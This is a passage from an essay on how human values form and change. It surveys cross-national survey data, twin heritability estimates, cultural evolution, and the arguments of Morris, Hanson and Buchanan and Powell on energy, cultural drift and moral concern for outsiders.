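Since 1981, the World Values Survey has asked people around the world about topics like divorce, religion and raising children. Its founder, the American political scientist Ronald Inglehart, believed that people form their basic priorities while growing up and mostly keep them. In his view, people who grow up in poverty or danger care more about order and economic security, while those who grow up safe care more about freedom and self-expression. The values of a country that gets richer would then change as its older people die. In Western Europe around 1970, older people were indeed much more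 likely than the young to choose "maintaining order" and "fighting rising prices" over free speech and having more say in government.

*Are the world's cultures growing apart?* (2024) describes a study in which Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev found that countries' values had diverged, although many people expected countries to become more alike as they grew richer and watched the same films. They compared answers to 40 survey questions from about 406,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, and found that countries had moved apart on 27 of the questions. The spread between national averages grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. The share of Australians who listed obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%.

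Growing wealth doesn't seem to change values in the same direction in every country. Between 2000 and 2020, average wealth grew by a similar amount in Canada and Hong Kong, but acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada. Teaching children to work hard also became less important to Canadians and more important to people in Hong Kong.

The divergence has slowed, however, and countries in the same region have become more alike. Among 33 countries with data from all three decades, values grew more distinctive between the 1990s and the 2000s but not measurably after that. The World Values Survey's eighth wave, dated 2024–2026, should help show whether countries are still moving apart.

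These results are compatible with the shared ranking that Schwartz and Bardi found. An Australian and a Pakistani can both care more about kindness than power and still disagree about divorce. The survey records what people think of divorce but not why. As with Anna's vegetarianism, someone who comes to accept divorce may have changed her values or only her beliefs about its effects.

### What twins can and can't reveal

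People also disagree with their own neighbours, and researchers use twins to estimate how much of this is due to genes. Identical twins have almost exactly the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people. If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, the extra similarity of identical twins reflects the other half. Doubling it gives a simple estimate of heritability, the share of the differences among people in a population that is associated with genetic differences:

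heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

Suppose researchers ask twins how important tradition is to them, and the answers correlate at 0.50 for identical twins and 0.30 for fraternal twins. The heritability is 2 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.40, so genetic differences are associated with 40% of the variation in how much people value tradition. Subtracting 0.40 from the identical twins' correlation of 0.50 leaves 0.10, which comes from things the twins share, such as a home. The remaining 50% of the variation comes from experiences that only one twin had and from measurement error.

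In 2005 the political scientists John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing compared the views of identical and fraternal American twins on 28 political topics, and estimated an average heritability of about a third. Such estimates can be too high if people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins. They can also be too low, because people tend to marry those who share their views. Their fraternal twins then share more of the relevant genes, which makes them more similar to each other and narrows the difference from identical twins.

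Even a highly heritable value can change enormously in a whole population. A person's score on a value is roughly the sum of a genetic part G and an environmental part E. If the two are independent, heritability is:

Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E))

Heritability is the share of the variance in a trait, or how much people differ in it, that is due to genetic differences. Suppose a new school system made everyone three points more tolerant on a ten-point scale, and nobody was already near the top. The average would rise, but people would differ from one another as much as before, so the twin correlations and the heritability would stay the same. This has happened with height, which is about 80% heritable in rich countries. South Korean women born in the 1990s are about 20 centimetres taller than those born a century earlier, and their genes can't have changed much in that time.

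A trait can also be genetic without being heritable in this sense. People have two hands because of their genes, but the heritability of the number of hands is close to zero, since most differences come from accidents or problems in the womb. If everyone inherited the same concern for their children, twin studies would find no heritability for it. Twin studies can help explain why one person is more traditional than another, but they can't show whether evolution gave everyone the same deep values.

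### Following the same people for years

Inglehart's theory implies that adults' basic priorities mostly stay the same. Univers' *Atlas of European Values* reports that most people do give almost the same answers to moral and political questions throughout their lives, and that the greatest changes occur between generations.

The best way to check whether people's values change is to question the same people repeatedly. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, by Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years, starting when they were between 16 and 84. Most of the change was among Millennials, who came to care more about security and self-direction and less about power and stimulation. Older adults changed much less, and the oldest generation didn't change at all. Ingmar Leijen's 2025 doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Human Values*, includes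 these results.

Millennials also valued pleasure more than any older generation did. In VU Amsterdam's *What we find important changes over time* (2025), Leijen suggests that they will keep doing so as they age, because pleasure mattered as much to them at the end of the 12-year study as at the start. It's too early to be confident about this, because even the oldest Millennials, whom he defines as people born between 1980 and 1992, were only about 40 when the study ended.

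*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (2024) uses the same Dutch panel but reaches rather different conclusions. It covers 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 over 11 years, and reports that there were few differences between generations and that people's values kept changing until late adulthood.

The two studies used different samples, but a deeper difficulty is that a person's age is always the current year minus her year of birth, so researchers can't vary one of the three while holding the other two constant. Suppose people rate security 0.02 points higher with each year of age. The same data would appear if ageing had no effect, but everyone's rating rose by 0.02 each calendar year and, in any given year, people rated security 0.02 points lower than those born a year before them. Researchers need a further assumption to choose between these accounts, and different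 assumptions can make generations seem more or less important.

The Dutch survey also asks rather little about each value. Participants rate single words or short phrases, such as "freedom" or "an exciting life". Researchers then subtract each person's average rating from their scores, so a rise in security means that it became more important relative to other values. Smallenbroek and colleagues could build reliable measures for only eight of Schwartz's ten types, and power wasn't one of them, so the finding that Millennials came to care less about power is less certain. The only item they assigned to security was "national security", which people might rate higher after a terrorist attack without becoming more cautious in their own lives.

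Some life events seem to change values. The Finnish psychologist Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and his colleagues surveyed people of Finnish descent before and after they moved from Russia to Finland. After the move, the migrants cared more about security and universalism and less about power and achievement. These changes had partly reversed by a follow-up survey, so some of them may have been a reaction to the upheaval of moving.

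If people's views on particular issues rest on their general values, their values should change first and their views should follow. Leijen's thesis examines this with 1,044 people questioned between 2008 and 2020. Changes in values predicted later changes in views on topics like marriage and income equality, but changes in views also predicted later changes in values. Both effects were small. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025), a published study from this line of work, reports that the influence of values on views seemed stronger. Still, a person's view of marriage sometimes helps to change her general values rather than just following from them.

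Averages can also make people's values look more stable than they are. If one retired teacher comes to value adventure more and another comes to value it less, their generation's average can stay the same.

### The same values with different weights

People everywhere may have the same set of values but differ in how much weight they give each one. Curry and colleagues favour something like this view. They couldn't measure the weights, but they had the impression that some societies put family before the wider group while others did the opposite. In nine of their passages, helping family conflicted with helping the group.

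The philosopher David Wong, in another comment on their study, gives an example from China. Confucius said a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, said a son should follow what is right rather than his father. Both presumably cared about family and justice. If family has a weight of 3 and justice a weight of 2, the son keeps quiet, and if the weights are reversed, he reports his father.

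This theory fits much of the evidence, including the African exception to the shared ranking, since people there recognised the same values but put conformity first. It fits less well when societies disagree about what a value covers. An abolitionist and a slaveholder might give property the same weight but disagree about whether a human being can be property. A defender of the theory could say that they differ in how much weight they give to freedom. But if every disagreement can be described as a difference in weights, the theory predicts as little as the idea that Garry only ever wanted pleasure.

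A fixed set of values would not show that deep values are fixed, because which value is deepest could still change. Suppose a woman has always cared about both her family and fairness. She would once have lied in court for her brother, but twenty years later she would testify against him. She still cares about both, but her deepest value has changed from family to fairness, because she used to judge what was fair by what she owed her family and now judges what she owes her family by what is fair.

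### Whether a common core would have to be evolved

Suppose people everywhere value kindness to those close to them and look down on those who betray their friends. Natural selection could explain this, but so could the fact that all people face similar problems. Everyone starts life as a helpless baby, depends on other people and sometimes wants what somebody else has. A society that taught its children to betray one another wouldn't last long. The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that people everywhere throw spears with the pointed end first, which doesn't mean there is a gene for doing so.

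Schwartz and Bardi think nations agree on values partly because people resist values that clash with human nature, and partly because parents and leaders discourage values that would make a group fall apart. They also checked whether nations might have picked up values from their neighbours. Outside Africa, a nation's ratings were hardly any closer to those of its own region than to the world average, so borrowing between neighbours can't explain much of the agreement. Borrowing on a larger scale still might, since teachers and students nearly everywhere have spent years in similar kinds of schools.

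Circumstances explain the exception to their ranking more easily than genes do. Students in Fiji and the Philippines aren't especially closely related to students in Ghana, but all three groups put the same value first. That suggests their lives had something in common, although it doesn't show what.

Curry and colleagues' results don't settle the matter either, because their theory allows both biological and cultural solutions to problems of cooperation. Bloom complains that they don't say specifically which morals are innate and which people learn. They reply that if at least some of the machinery is innate, people's morals should be moderately heritable, with different genes involved in different morals. Such a finding would show that genes affect how strongly people hold these morals, but as the example of hands shows, it wouldn't explain why everyone holds them to some degree.

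Better evidence would come from cases where circumstances change. If people value returning favours only because they depend on their neighbours, they should gradually stop caring about it once they can buy everything they need from strangers. If they still care many generations later, and their children care before anyone has taught them to, an inherited disposition is much more likely.

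## How culture produces and changes values

A value can outlast the circumstances that produced it without being genetic, because children also learn values from the people who bring them up. Ploughing takes a lot of strength, so where people farmed with ploughs, men tended to work in the fields and women at home. *Norm Dynamics* (Gelfand, Gavrilets and Nunn, 2023) describes a study of 1,400 ethnic groups, which found that people whose ancestors used ploughs are still less likely to approve of women having jobs, even though most jobs no longer depend on who can handle a plough.

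Cultural evolution is change in socially learned traits through variation, copying and unequal survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* explains that natural selection requires offspring to resemble their parents, but the resemblance can come from either genes or teaching. Darwin applied the idea to languages.

### From a habit to a deep value

A few families in a fishing village might start giving part of a good catch to neighbours who caught nothing, because they invented the custom, misunderstood an older one, or saw it somewhere else. Contact with other people can change adults' views considerably. Pakistan allocates visas for the pilgrimage to Mecca by lottery, so researchers could compare winners with losers. The pilgrims became more religious but also more supportive of equality for women, apparently because they had met Muslims with more liberal views.

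Whether sharing spreads through the village depends on whom the other villagers copy. People tend to copy the majority and anyone who is successful or has prestige. Joseph Henrich, who organised the ultimatum games in small-scale societies, thinks humans owe their success as a species more to this copying than to individual intelligence. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the field, stress that someone who accepts most of what her elders do without demanding reasons will also learn their mistakes.

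Copying the majority also makes a group more uniform. Imagine that each child watches three adults, chosen at random, and does whatever at least two of them do. If a share p of the adults give away food, the share of children who grow up to do so is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If 60% of the adults in one village share food, about 65% of the next generation will, then 72%, 80% and 90% of the three generations after that. In another village that started at 40%, sharing would fall to 10% over the same four generations. The two villages would end up with opposite customs, though they began fairly alike and nobody's genes had changed.

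So far sharing is only a habit. It becomes a final value when people internalise it, which means they share for its own sake and no longer just to win praise or avoid trouble. A woman who has internalised sharing feels bad about keeping a whole catch even if nobody would find out. Allport's sailor similarly came to love the sea after first going there to earn a living. He went through both stages himself, though, whereas the person who first shared food as a means to something else may have been the woman's great-grandmother.

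Children are quick to treat customs this way. Gelfand and colleagues describe three-year-olds who protested vigorously when a puppet got an arbitrary action wrong, although they had only just learned it. Children in different countries seem to learn norms at a similar rate, and they become more like adults in their own culture at around eight to ten. These findings fit the view that people inherit a readiness to adopt norms and learn the content from those around them, though some researchers dispute that view. In a model by Sergey Gavrilets and Richerson, a wide range of conditions leads selection to favour the ability to internalise norms. Most people in the model internalise norms moderately, while a few would make extreme sacrifices for the group and a few ignore norms completely.

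A society's norms can also change when people learn what others already think, without anybody's values changing. In one Saudi study, most young married men privately supported women working outside the home, but they greatly underestimated how many other men agreed. After researchers told them the real figure, more women joined the workforce over the following months.

Families that share keep less for themselves, so selfish families might prosper and others might copy them. But Boyd and Richerson showed in 1992 that cooperation can last if some people punish both cheats and anyone who fails to punish them. The same kind of punishment can also sustain almost any other custom, however pointless or harmful. Competition between groups may then determine which customs survive. If the sharing village gets through bad winters while the selfish one starves, moves away or starts copying its neighbours,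 sharing will spread along the coast.

Many biologists doubt that genes often spread by helping whole groups, partly because marriage and migration keep mixing the genes of neighbouring groups. This mixing is less of a threat to customs, since a bride who moves from a selfish village to a generous one will probably learn to share. The villagers' generosity would then have evolved through culture rather than genes. They would value it for its own sake, even if they didn't know that it had kept their ancestors alive.

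After German reunification, people from the former East remained more supportive of government redistribution than people from the former West. Culture must have produced this difference, because four decades of separation were far too short for genetic differences to evolve. It is less clear whether the two groups differed in their deep values, because they may just have had different beliefs about what governments do well.

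### Morris on energy and values

The historian Ian Morris, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), applies this kind of explanation to the last twenty thousand years. He argues that the way a society gets its energy determines which values help it succeed, so that "each age gets the thought it needs". His comparison looks roughly like this:

| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
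| Energy used per person per day | About 5,000 kcal | Up to about 35,000 kcal | About 120,000 kcal in rich countries |
| Share of deaths due to violence | About 10% | About 5% | Under 1% |
| Attitude to violence | Fairly tolerant | Less tolerant | Very intolerant |
| Attitude to hierarchy | Against most kinds | In favour | Against most kinds, but more tolerant of differences in wealth |

Foragers have to keep moving, so nobody can accumulate much, and people who resent a bully can camp elsewhere. Farmers stay in one place and need irrigation, roads and armies. Morris thinks farming societies where people obeyed their superiors organised these better and outcompeted the rest. Industrial societies do best when they can use everyone's talents, which favours democracy and equality between the sexes.

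Morris doesn't think energy forces anyone to adopt particular values. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2022), *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*, he says that energy changes what people gain or lose by their choices, and that those who choose wrongly suffer for it. Nobody in nineteenth-century Britain had to give up defending slavery, but by the end of the century anyone who still defended it looked like a crackpot.

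*Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (Pitetti, 2017) discusses a research trip to Kenya that Morris uses to illustrate his theory. Morris and his companion arrived determined not to behave like colonial anthropologists with local servants. They soon found that they couldn't manage alone, and hired local women to cook and fetch water. Morris says that he adopted the values of a farming society. Pitetti replies that Kenya is part of the same fossil-fuel economy as England, and that Morris had relied on poorly paid foreign labour all along without having to see it. The story is a poor example of Morris's theory in any case, because competition between societies takes generations and Morris changed his mind as soon as he needed water. This suggests that he changed his views on how to get water rather than his values.

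Several critics argue that Morris's three categories leave out too much. The novelist Margaret Atwood noticed that he had left out herders, and he admitted it. Ranalli (2016), in *Fueling Value Change*, adds that warlike herders became the ruling class in many farming societies, including parts of China, India and Persia, so lords and peasants often had different values. The classicist Richard Seaford objects that ancient Athens was a farming society but doesn't fit the farming pattern. Morris answers that all scholarship simplifies, and that how much to simplify depends on the question.

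That reasonably answers the charge of leaving things out, but Athens raises a different problem. Morris explains trading cities like Athens and Venice by the extra energy they got through trade. Ranalli thinks a simpler explanation is that trade rewards individual initiative and lets people rise in society, however much energy it brings in. If so, values depend on how people organise their work and government, and energy matters only when it affects that organisation. A reviewer of *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* in The Humanist similarly points out that Norway and Russia both got rich from fossil fuels but have very different politics.

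The Humanist's reviewer also suggests that people's real values may never have changed. Perhaps everyone has always wanted their children to do well, and peasants professed loyalty to the king because it was safer. This applies the claim that only superficial values change to whole societies. There is some evidence against it. Anthropologists who lived among peasants in the twentieth century regularly found that the peasants saw knowing their place as part of being a good person. Rebels in farming societies usually wanted a better king rather than no king. Many peasants therefore seem to have internalised hierarchy. But few peasants before modern times could write, so nobody knows how many only pretended to accept it.

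Christine Korsgaard, who also wrote a response for Morris's book, argues that some things really are valuable and that societies can make moral progress. She wonders whether Morris believes that anything has real moral value. Even if Morris is right about why hierarchy spread, that wouldn't make it good. Ranalli points out that a society organised like ancient Rome may last for centuries, but that this does little to console its slaves.

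### Hanson on the return to forager values

In *Staying Like Foragers*, Robin Hanson (2026) offers a variant of this history in which people never became fully comfortable with farmers' values. Farming cultures imposed obedience, hard work and strict sexual rules because communities without them fared badly. As people have become rich and safe, they have felt able to return to ways of life that come more naturally, with more equality, leisure and talk.

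Morris and Hanson therefore disagree about why farmers' values are disappearing. Morris thinks equality is winning because it works better in an industrial economy. Hanson thinks the pressure on cultures has weakened, so people can follow inherited inclinations that farming had suppressed. But even if Hanson is right, for several thousand years culture kept most people living by values that went against those inclinations, so the inclinations don't fix anyone's values.

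In May 2026 Hanson tested his idea with three large language models. He asked them to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods, and to score each change as a move towards forager ways, towards farmer ways, or neither. Of the changes that the models could classify, the share towards forager ways was 37% between 1400 and 1726, 59% and 65% in the next two centuries, and 89% since 1926.

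The result is suggestive but weak evidence. The same models chose the changes and scored them, and they may well have learned about Hanson's theory from his earlier writing, because he has discussed it since 2010. He reports no check by people who didn't know the hypothesis, such as the one Curry and colleagues used. The percentages also leave out every change that fitted neither category. If the models had set aside 40 of the 100 recent changes, for example, 89% would mean 53 changes towards forager ways and 7 towards farmer ways. The total also depends on how the models divide history into separate changes, because votes for women, jobs for women and easier divorce could count as three changes or as one.

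Even a perfect count would only show which way values had moved. Morris also expects people to become less fond of hierarchy after an industrial revolution, so the 89% fits his theory about as well as Hanson's. Attitudes to violence might help distinguish the two theories. If people were simply returning to forager values, and Morris is right about what those were, they should be growing more tolerant of violence, but they have become much less tolerant. Survey results fit neither theory well, since Canada and Hong Kong grew richer by similar amounts while their values moved apart. It is also uncertain what foragers valued, because anthropologists have mostly studied recent foragers, who live on land that farmers didn't want and may differ from those of twelve thousand years ago.

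### Cultural drift

In another post, *Our Big Oops*, Hanson worries about where this leads. He compares humanity to a driver who stays on the road only if the car isn't going too fast and he can see and steer well enough. Similarly, cultural evolution can produce values that help a society survive only if there are enough different cultures, the unsuccessful ones disappear, and neither the world nor the cultures change too quickly.

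Hanson says that three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of fairly separate peasant cultures. War, famine and disease often destroyed the ones that went wrong. The world's population took about a thousand years to double. Since then, most of these cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single worldwide culture of elites. Cultures now rarely die, while the world economy doubles in less than twenty years. Activists also campaign successfully for big changes in values without asking whether a society that adopts them will last.

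Hanson concludes that values are drifting and becoming maladaptive, meaning that groups who hold them will tend to shrink or disappear. He locates the problem in shared norms, such as when to marry, which are hard for one person to change alone. He doesn't see the same problem in technology or business, where one firm can try something new and others can copy it if it works. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift*, he adds that most changes in values come at the end of a fight, and the winners then explain why everyone should be pleased with the result. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, he argues that abstract values drift more because people have to work them out from examples. Two children who watch their father return a lost wallet might both learn to return wallets, but one might conclude that rules matter and the other that kindness does.

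Hanson's best example is the fall in birth rates. Some religious groups, like the Amish, still double about every twenty years. At that rate, 400,000 people would become 13 billion in three centuries. Hanson expects the rest of the world's population to peak and decline, and innovation to slow to a halt.

Gelfand and colleagues partly support Hanson's worry. They think war and other competition between groups eliminated harmful norms more often in the past than today. They also give examples of values that have become harmful. Indians who moved to another state often kept buying the foods they grew up with, even where these were expensive, and the worst affected ate 7% fewer calories than they could have by adopting the local diet. But it can be hard to tell which customs are harmful. In 1979 a development project made Balinese farmers abandon their religious planting customs. The developers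 hadn't realised that these customs controlled pests.

The claim that the world has a single culture is also doubtful. National averages in the World Values Survey have moved apart, as described earlier. Elites may be more alike than these averages suggest, but Hanson would need evidence about elites to show that. A value can also disappear without its holders dying out. Support for slavery collapsed mainly because people changed their minds, and people can still drop a value that works badly. Hanson replies that people mostly copy those with high status, and that what gives people status may be drifting too.

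The long-range forecast is the weakest part of the argument. If the group of 400,000 took forty years to double instead of twenty, it would number only about 72 million after three centuries. It could also lose members, or become more liberal as it grew. The essay *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, broadly sympathetic to Hanson, questions whether a smaller population would really stop innovating. It quotes Boyd, who thinks that universities and other specialised institutions have made progress much less dependent on population size. Hanson thinks Boyd doesn't know the economic research on this, but accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going.

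*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises another objection, that it's unclear who drift is bad for. If the Amish replace a liberal culture that has stopped having children, cultural evolution is working normally. Hanson replies in the comments that people who love their culture should want to prevent its replacement, as Romans who loved theirs should have. This is a fair reason for them to worry, but it appeals to values they already have. A liberal society might also have to give up some of the freedoms that made it worth saving in order to survive.

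### Whether adaptation is anyone's deepest value

Hanson goes further and suggests that adaptation is what people value most deeply. He begins with how people interpret their own tastes. Someone whose favourite foods keep changing may notice that they are all spicy and conclude that she really likes spice. But people seldom examine a taste that formed early and has never changed. A man might have become keen on music as a boy because people praised his playing, then forgotten this and come to think of music as one of his fundamental values. Hanson thinks the man's interest would probably decline a great deal if the attention stopped, but it never does, so the man doesn't find out.

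Hanson then argues that evolution, both genetic and cultural, is what shapes people's choices most slowly and on the largest scale. It favours adaptive choices and suppresses the others. He concludes that if anything counts as a person's deepest value, it is adaptation.

The music lover is a good warning against trusting people's accounts of what they value. But praise starting his interest doesn't show that he values music for the sake of praise, any more than Allport's banker values the sea for the sake of wages. It would help to know whether he still plays when he is alone. Even if his interest did fade without praise, praise might have kept it going without being his reason for it, just as a father needs sleep to enjoy his children's company but doesn't love them for the sake of sleep.

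The larger difficulty is that a process can select people's values without being something they value, as couples who use contraception show. Adaptation would be a deep value only if it justified people's other values. If asked why he plays, the musician might mention the beauty of a Schubert sonata or admit that he likes applause. He would hardly say that musical people used to leave more descendants, and learning that they hadn't would give him no reason to stop playing.

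Hanson's own worry about drift also counts against him here. If adaptation were everyone's deepest value, people who became convinced that their way of life was maladaptive would want to change it. Some might, but others could accept everything Hanson says about birth rates and still not want more children.

Hanson has a better argument for taking adaptation seriously: lineages with maladaptive habits disappear. Adaptation is therefore instrumentally valuable to anyone who hopes to achieve something through distant descendants. But the argument doesn't give someone who mainly wants to look after her friends any reason to care about adaptation.

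A person can still come to value adaptation for its own sake. Hanson may have done so when he put it ahead of his libertarian principles. But he had to choose between two things he cared about, a choice that most people have never made and that evolution has not settled for them.

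## Whether evolved group loyalty limits moral concern

If evolution has fixed any human value, loyalty to one's own group is a likely candidate. People everywhere favour their own side, as some leading theories of how morality evolved predict. Yet many people now think that foreigners, severely disabled people and farm animals matter for their own sake, although helping them may bring nothing in return. Concern for outsiders is therefore a good test of whether values can go beyond what natural selection favoured.

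### The evolutionary conservative argument

Evolutionary conservatism is the view that human nature leaves little room for this kind of concern. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), find it in the work of the philosopher Stephen Asma, the political theorist Francis Fukuyama and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who wrote that love within groups "may be the most we can accomplish". The argument runs roughly as follows:

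1. Morality evolved because it helped the members of a group cooperate while they competed with other groups.
2. Groups that spent much effort on outsiders would have lost this competition, so selection favoured people who cared mainly about their own group.
3. Culture can do little to change this tendency.
4. So a morality that includes all people, or animals, goes against human nature and won't last.

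The usual defence of the first two premises starts with hunting. People armed with stone-tipped spears could kill a mammoth only by working together, and they would stop helping if one man kept the meat. Somebody had to punish him, but that was risky, and everyone else would benefit without taking the risk. Many theorists think a willingness to punish could spread only if groups that had it kept defeating groups that didn't, in which case kindness to the enemy would have been a handicap.

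Faria, Anomaly and Willy argue in *Enlightened Tribalism* (2024) that evolved group loyalty will always limit moral concern. They imagine some people with genes for helping outsiders only when their own group benefits (tribalists) and others with genes for being generous even to those who give nothing back (universalists). Suppose the population is half of each and people meet at random. Helping someone takes 1 from the helper and gives the other person 3. Universalists help everyone, while tribalists help only each other. A universalist always loses 1 and gets help half the time, which averages 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. A tribalist loses 1 half the time and always gets help, which averages 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. If these numbers stand for surviving children, the universalists will soon disappear.

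The universalists lose because they keep helping people who never help them. If they refused to help tribalists, both groups would average 1. A woman can believe a stranger's suffering matters without letting him exploit her. People can also adopt values from outside their family, so universalists might make converts faster than tribalists have children. Faria and colleagues accept that this could happen but doubt it will, because many people resist liberal ideas that interfere with family, community and tradition.

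It is also unclear how much evolutionary conservatives want to conclude. They might mean that inclusive ideals never affect what people do, that any gains will fade, that people are already as inclusive as they can be, or only that reformers will meet resistance. Buchanan and Powell largely accept the last claim, but it doesn't help anyone predict which reforms will fail.

### Buchanan and Powell's reply

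Buchanan and Powell reply that people already care about more than those who can help or harm their group. Societies grant rights to people too disabled to do either, and pass laws against cruelty to animals. British abolitionists persuaded the public to care about enslaved people across an ocean. They organised speaking tours by former slaves, gave clergymen ready-made sermons, and sent artists onto slave ships under false pretences to draw the conditions there.

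In *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu (2017) object that official declarations make people's motives look better than they are. A European Union treaty tells member states to pay "full regard" to animal welfare, but farmers there still raise and kill billions of animals for food. Only a few rich countries have met the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. These are good reasons to think that concern for outsiders is weak, but they don't show that it is absent. Parliament's 1833 abolition act went well beyond a declaration, since it led to freedom for about 800,000 people and cost taxpayers £20 million in compensation to slave owners.

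Buchanan and Powell also try to explain when concern for outsiders grows. They suggest that hostility to outsiders works like a defence found in some water fleas, which develop spines and a helmet only if they grow up in water containing chemical traces of predators. This armour uses energy and slows a flea down, so it is worth having only where there is danger. Strangers could bring violence, disease or competition for food, but they could also be trading partners, allies or future spouses. Selection would then have favoured people who became hostile when they noticed signs of danger and were friendlier when they didn't. Buchanan and Powell add that hostility can vary by degree.

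They therefore call inclusive morality a "luxury good", which spreads widely only where people are fairly safe, healthy and prosperous. It should shrink again if those conditions end, or if people merely believe they have, so leaders who benefit from hostility have a reason to exaggerate threats. Safety alone isn't enough. The abolitionists also needed printing presses, readers, free speech and a government that responded to public opinion.

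The comparison with fleas leaves unclear whether human hostility, once developed, is permanent. A flea that has grown armour keeps it for life, but Clarke (2019), in *The Space Between*, and Persson and Savulescu (2019), in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, both suggest that human hostility is more like a reaction that can come and go. If danger in childhood fixed how hostile people are, hostility in a country that became safe would fall only as a new generation grew up, much as Ronald Inglehart expected with other priorities. If hostility can lie dormant, adults could become friendlier after a few years of peace and turn hostile again within weeks. Buchanan and Powell mostly describe effects on development, but some of their evidence, such as harsh reactions to foreigners during epidemics, is about adults responding at once.

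### Whether threat makes people hostile

In 2006, Blake Riek and colleagues combined the results from 95 samples and found that people who feel threatened by another group tend to think badly of it. But people who already dislike a group may be quick to see it as a threat, so the correlation doesn't show that threat causes hostility.

Disease is one of the main threats in Buchanan and Powell's model. They rely on work by Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill, who found that people are more attached to their own group where infectious disease is more common. Elizabeth Cashdan and Matthew Steele looked for the same pattern in 186 mostly traditional societies. They found that parents emphasized obedience more where disease was common, but they found no link between disease and group loyalty or hostility to outsiders. Joshua Tybur and colleagues surveyed 11,501 people in 30 countries and found that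 disease was more closely related to support for traditional norms than to support for barriers between groups. Disease may therefore make people more conventional without making them much more hostile to outsiders.

The evidence on whether hard times increase hostility toward other groups is also mixed. In 1940 Carl Hovland and Robert Sears reported that lynchings in the American South had become more common when cotton prices fell. Donald Green and colleagues later extended the figures through the Great Depression, and the relationship disappeared. They also found no reliable link between unemployment and hate crimes in New York City from 1987 to 1995. Buchanan and Powell cite other research in which xenophobia rose during severe downturns, especially where minorities were conspicuous. Poverty may matter mainly when someone persuades people to blame a particular group for it.

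Buchanan and Powell's evidence on markets comes from Joseph Henrich's later games in 15 populations. People who bought more of their food, and so depended more on markets, tended to divide money more equally with an anonymous partner. This fits the idea that people learn to be fair to strangers when they regularly gain from dealing with them. But the partners came from the players' own communities, so the games show little about how people would treat a rival group.

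There is better evidence that people can quickly change whom they see as an outsider. Robert Kurzban, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides showed people photographs of basketball players, each with a remark from an argument between two racially mixed teams, and then asked who had said what. Anyone mentally sorting the players by race would tend to confuse players of the same race. When the players wore team colours, people mostly confused members of the same team, and race mattered much less. The change took less than four minutes. The experiment measured memory rather than concern, but it suggests that people evolved to notice alliances, not race in particular.

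### Whether safety is enough

Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence Moral Progress beyond the Expanding Circle*, thinks that Buchanan and Powell concede too much to evolutionary conservatives. Their model predicts that people won't care about outsiders in places full of poverty and ethnic violence, which is where such concern is most needed. Sauer concludes that the conservatives are right for most practical purposes.

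This is a serious problem for a country in a civil war, but less so when the people who need concern live far from the people who could offer it. Enslaved people in Jamaica needed the support of readers in Manchester, who could be fairly safe even though Jamaica was brutal.

One of the two ways Sauer suggests to make moral progress in harsh places is to change what disgusts people. Sympathy is hard to extend, but people can learn and unlearn disgust quickly, whether or not they are prosperous. People who find gay couples disgusting can stop feeling that way, or come to feel disgust at those who persecute gay couples. Sauer recognizes that relying on disgust is risky, because people have often used it to justify excluding others.

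His other suggestion is to use institutions that don't depend on sympathy. A baker sells bread to strangers because he wants their money, and markets allow millions of people to cooperate this way. Markets could make a violent place safer without first changing anyone's deep values, and wider moral concern might follow. But they do much less for those who have nothing to sell, like animals or people who aren't born yet.

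Persson and Savulescu similarly worry that Buchanan and Powell's own model explains why people might stop fearing outsiders but not why they would start to care about them. A merchant who no longer fears foreigners may trade with the rich ones and ignore the poor. Buchanan and Powell accept that safety only makes wider concern possible, and think people also need to examine and revise the moral rules they follow. Persson and Savulescu agree that people can do this, but don't see why it would lead the merchant to do more than trade.

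The abolitionists' methods suggest that argument can extend moral concern beyond a person's own group. Readers who already thought it wrong to chain up an innocent neighbour learned that enslaved people reasoned and suffered as their neighbours did. They then had to find some other difference that justified slavery or give up their old view of it. This kind of argument needs some existing concern to start from, but that concern can be for a small group.

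Threat also doesn't explain every limit on concern. Persson and Savulescu point out that people care more about their own children than about strangers, more about one visible victim than about thousands they only read about, and more about tomorrow than about the next century. People neglect future generations without seeing them as a threat. Nepotism is common even among rich families, because they still compete for power and status. Persson and Savulescu think evolution hard-wired these tendencies, and that safety and argument do little to weaken them.

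They are probably right that no culture will persuade most parents to love all children equally, but a father can love his daughter most and still refuse to let a factory poison someone else's child. Michael Brownstein and Daniel Kelly (2019), in a review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, add that such attachments are part of a good life. They cite a study of about 1.5 million people in 166 nations, which found that hardly anyone is very happy without strong social relationships. They worry that global markets and large institutions, which helped inclusive values spread, may also have damaged the communities where people form these relationships.

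The philosopher Kim Sterelny also rejects evolutionary conservatism, but in *Evolutionary Foundations for a Theory of Moral Progress?* he objects that Buchanan and Powell beg the question against people who believe that duties depend on relationships. Confucius, for example, might not see more equal concern for everyone as progress. The history of abolition and human rights shows that concern can widen, but whether it should is a separate moral question.

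### Whether morality began in war

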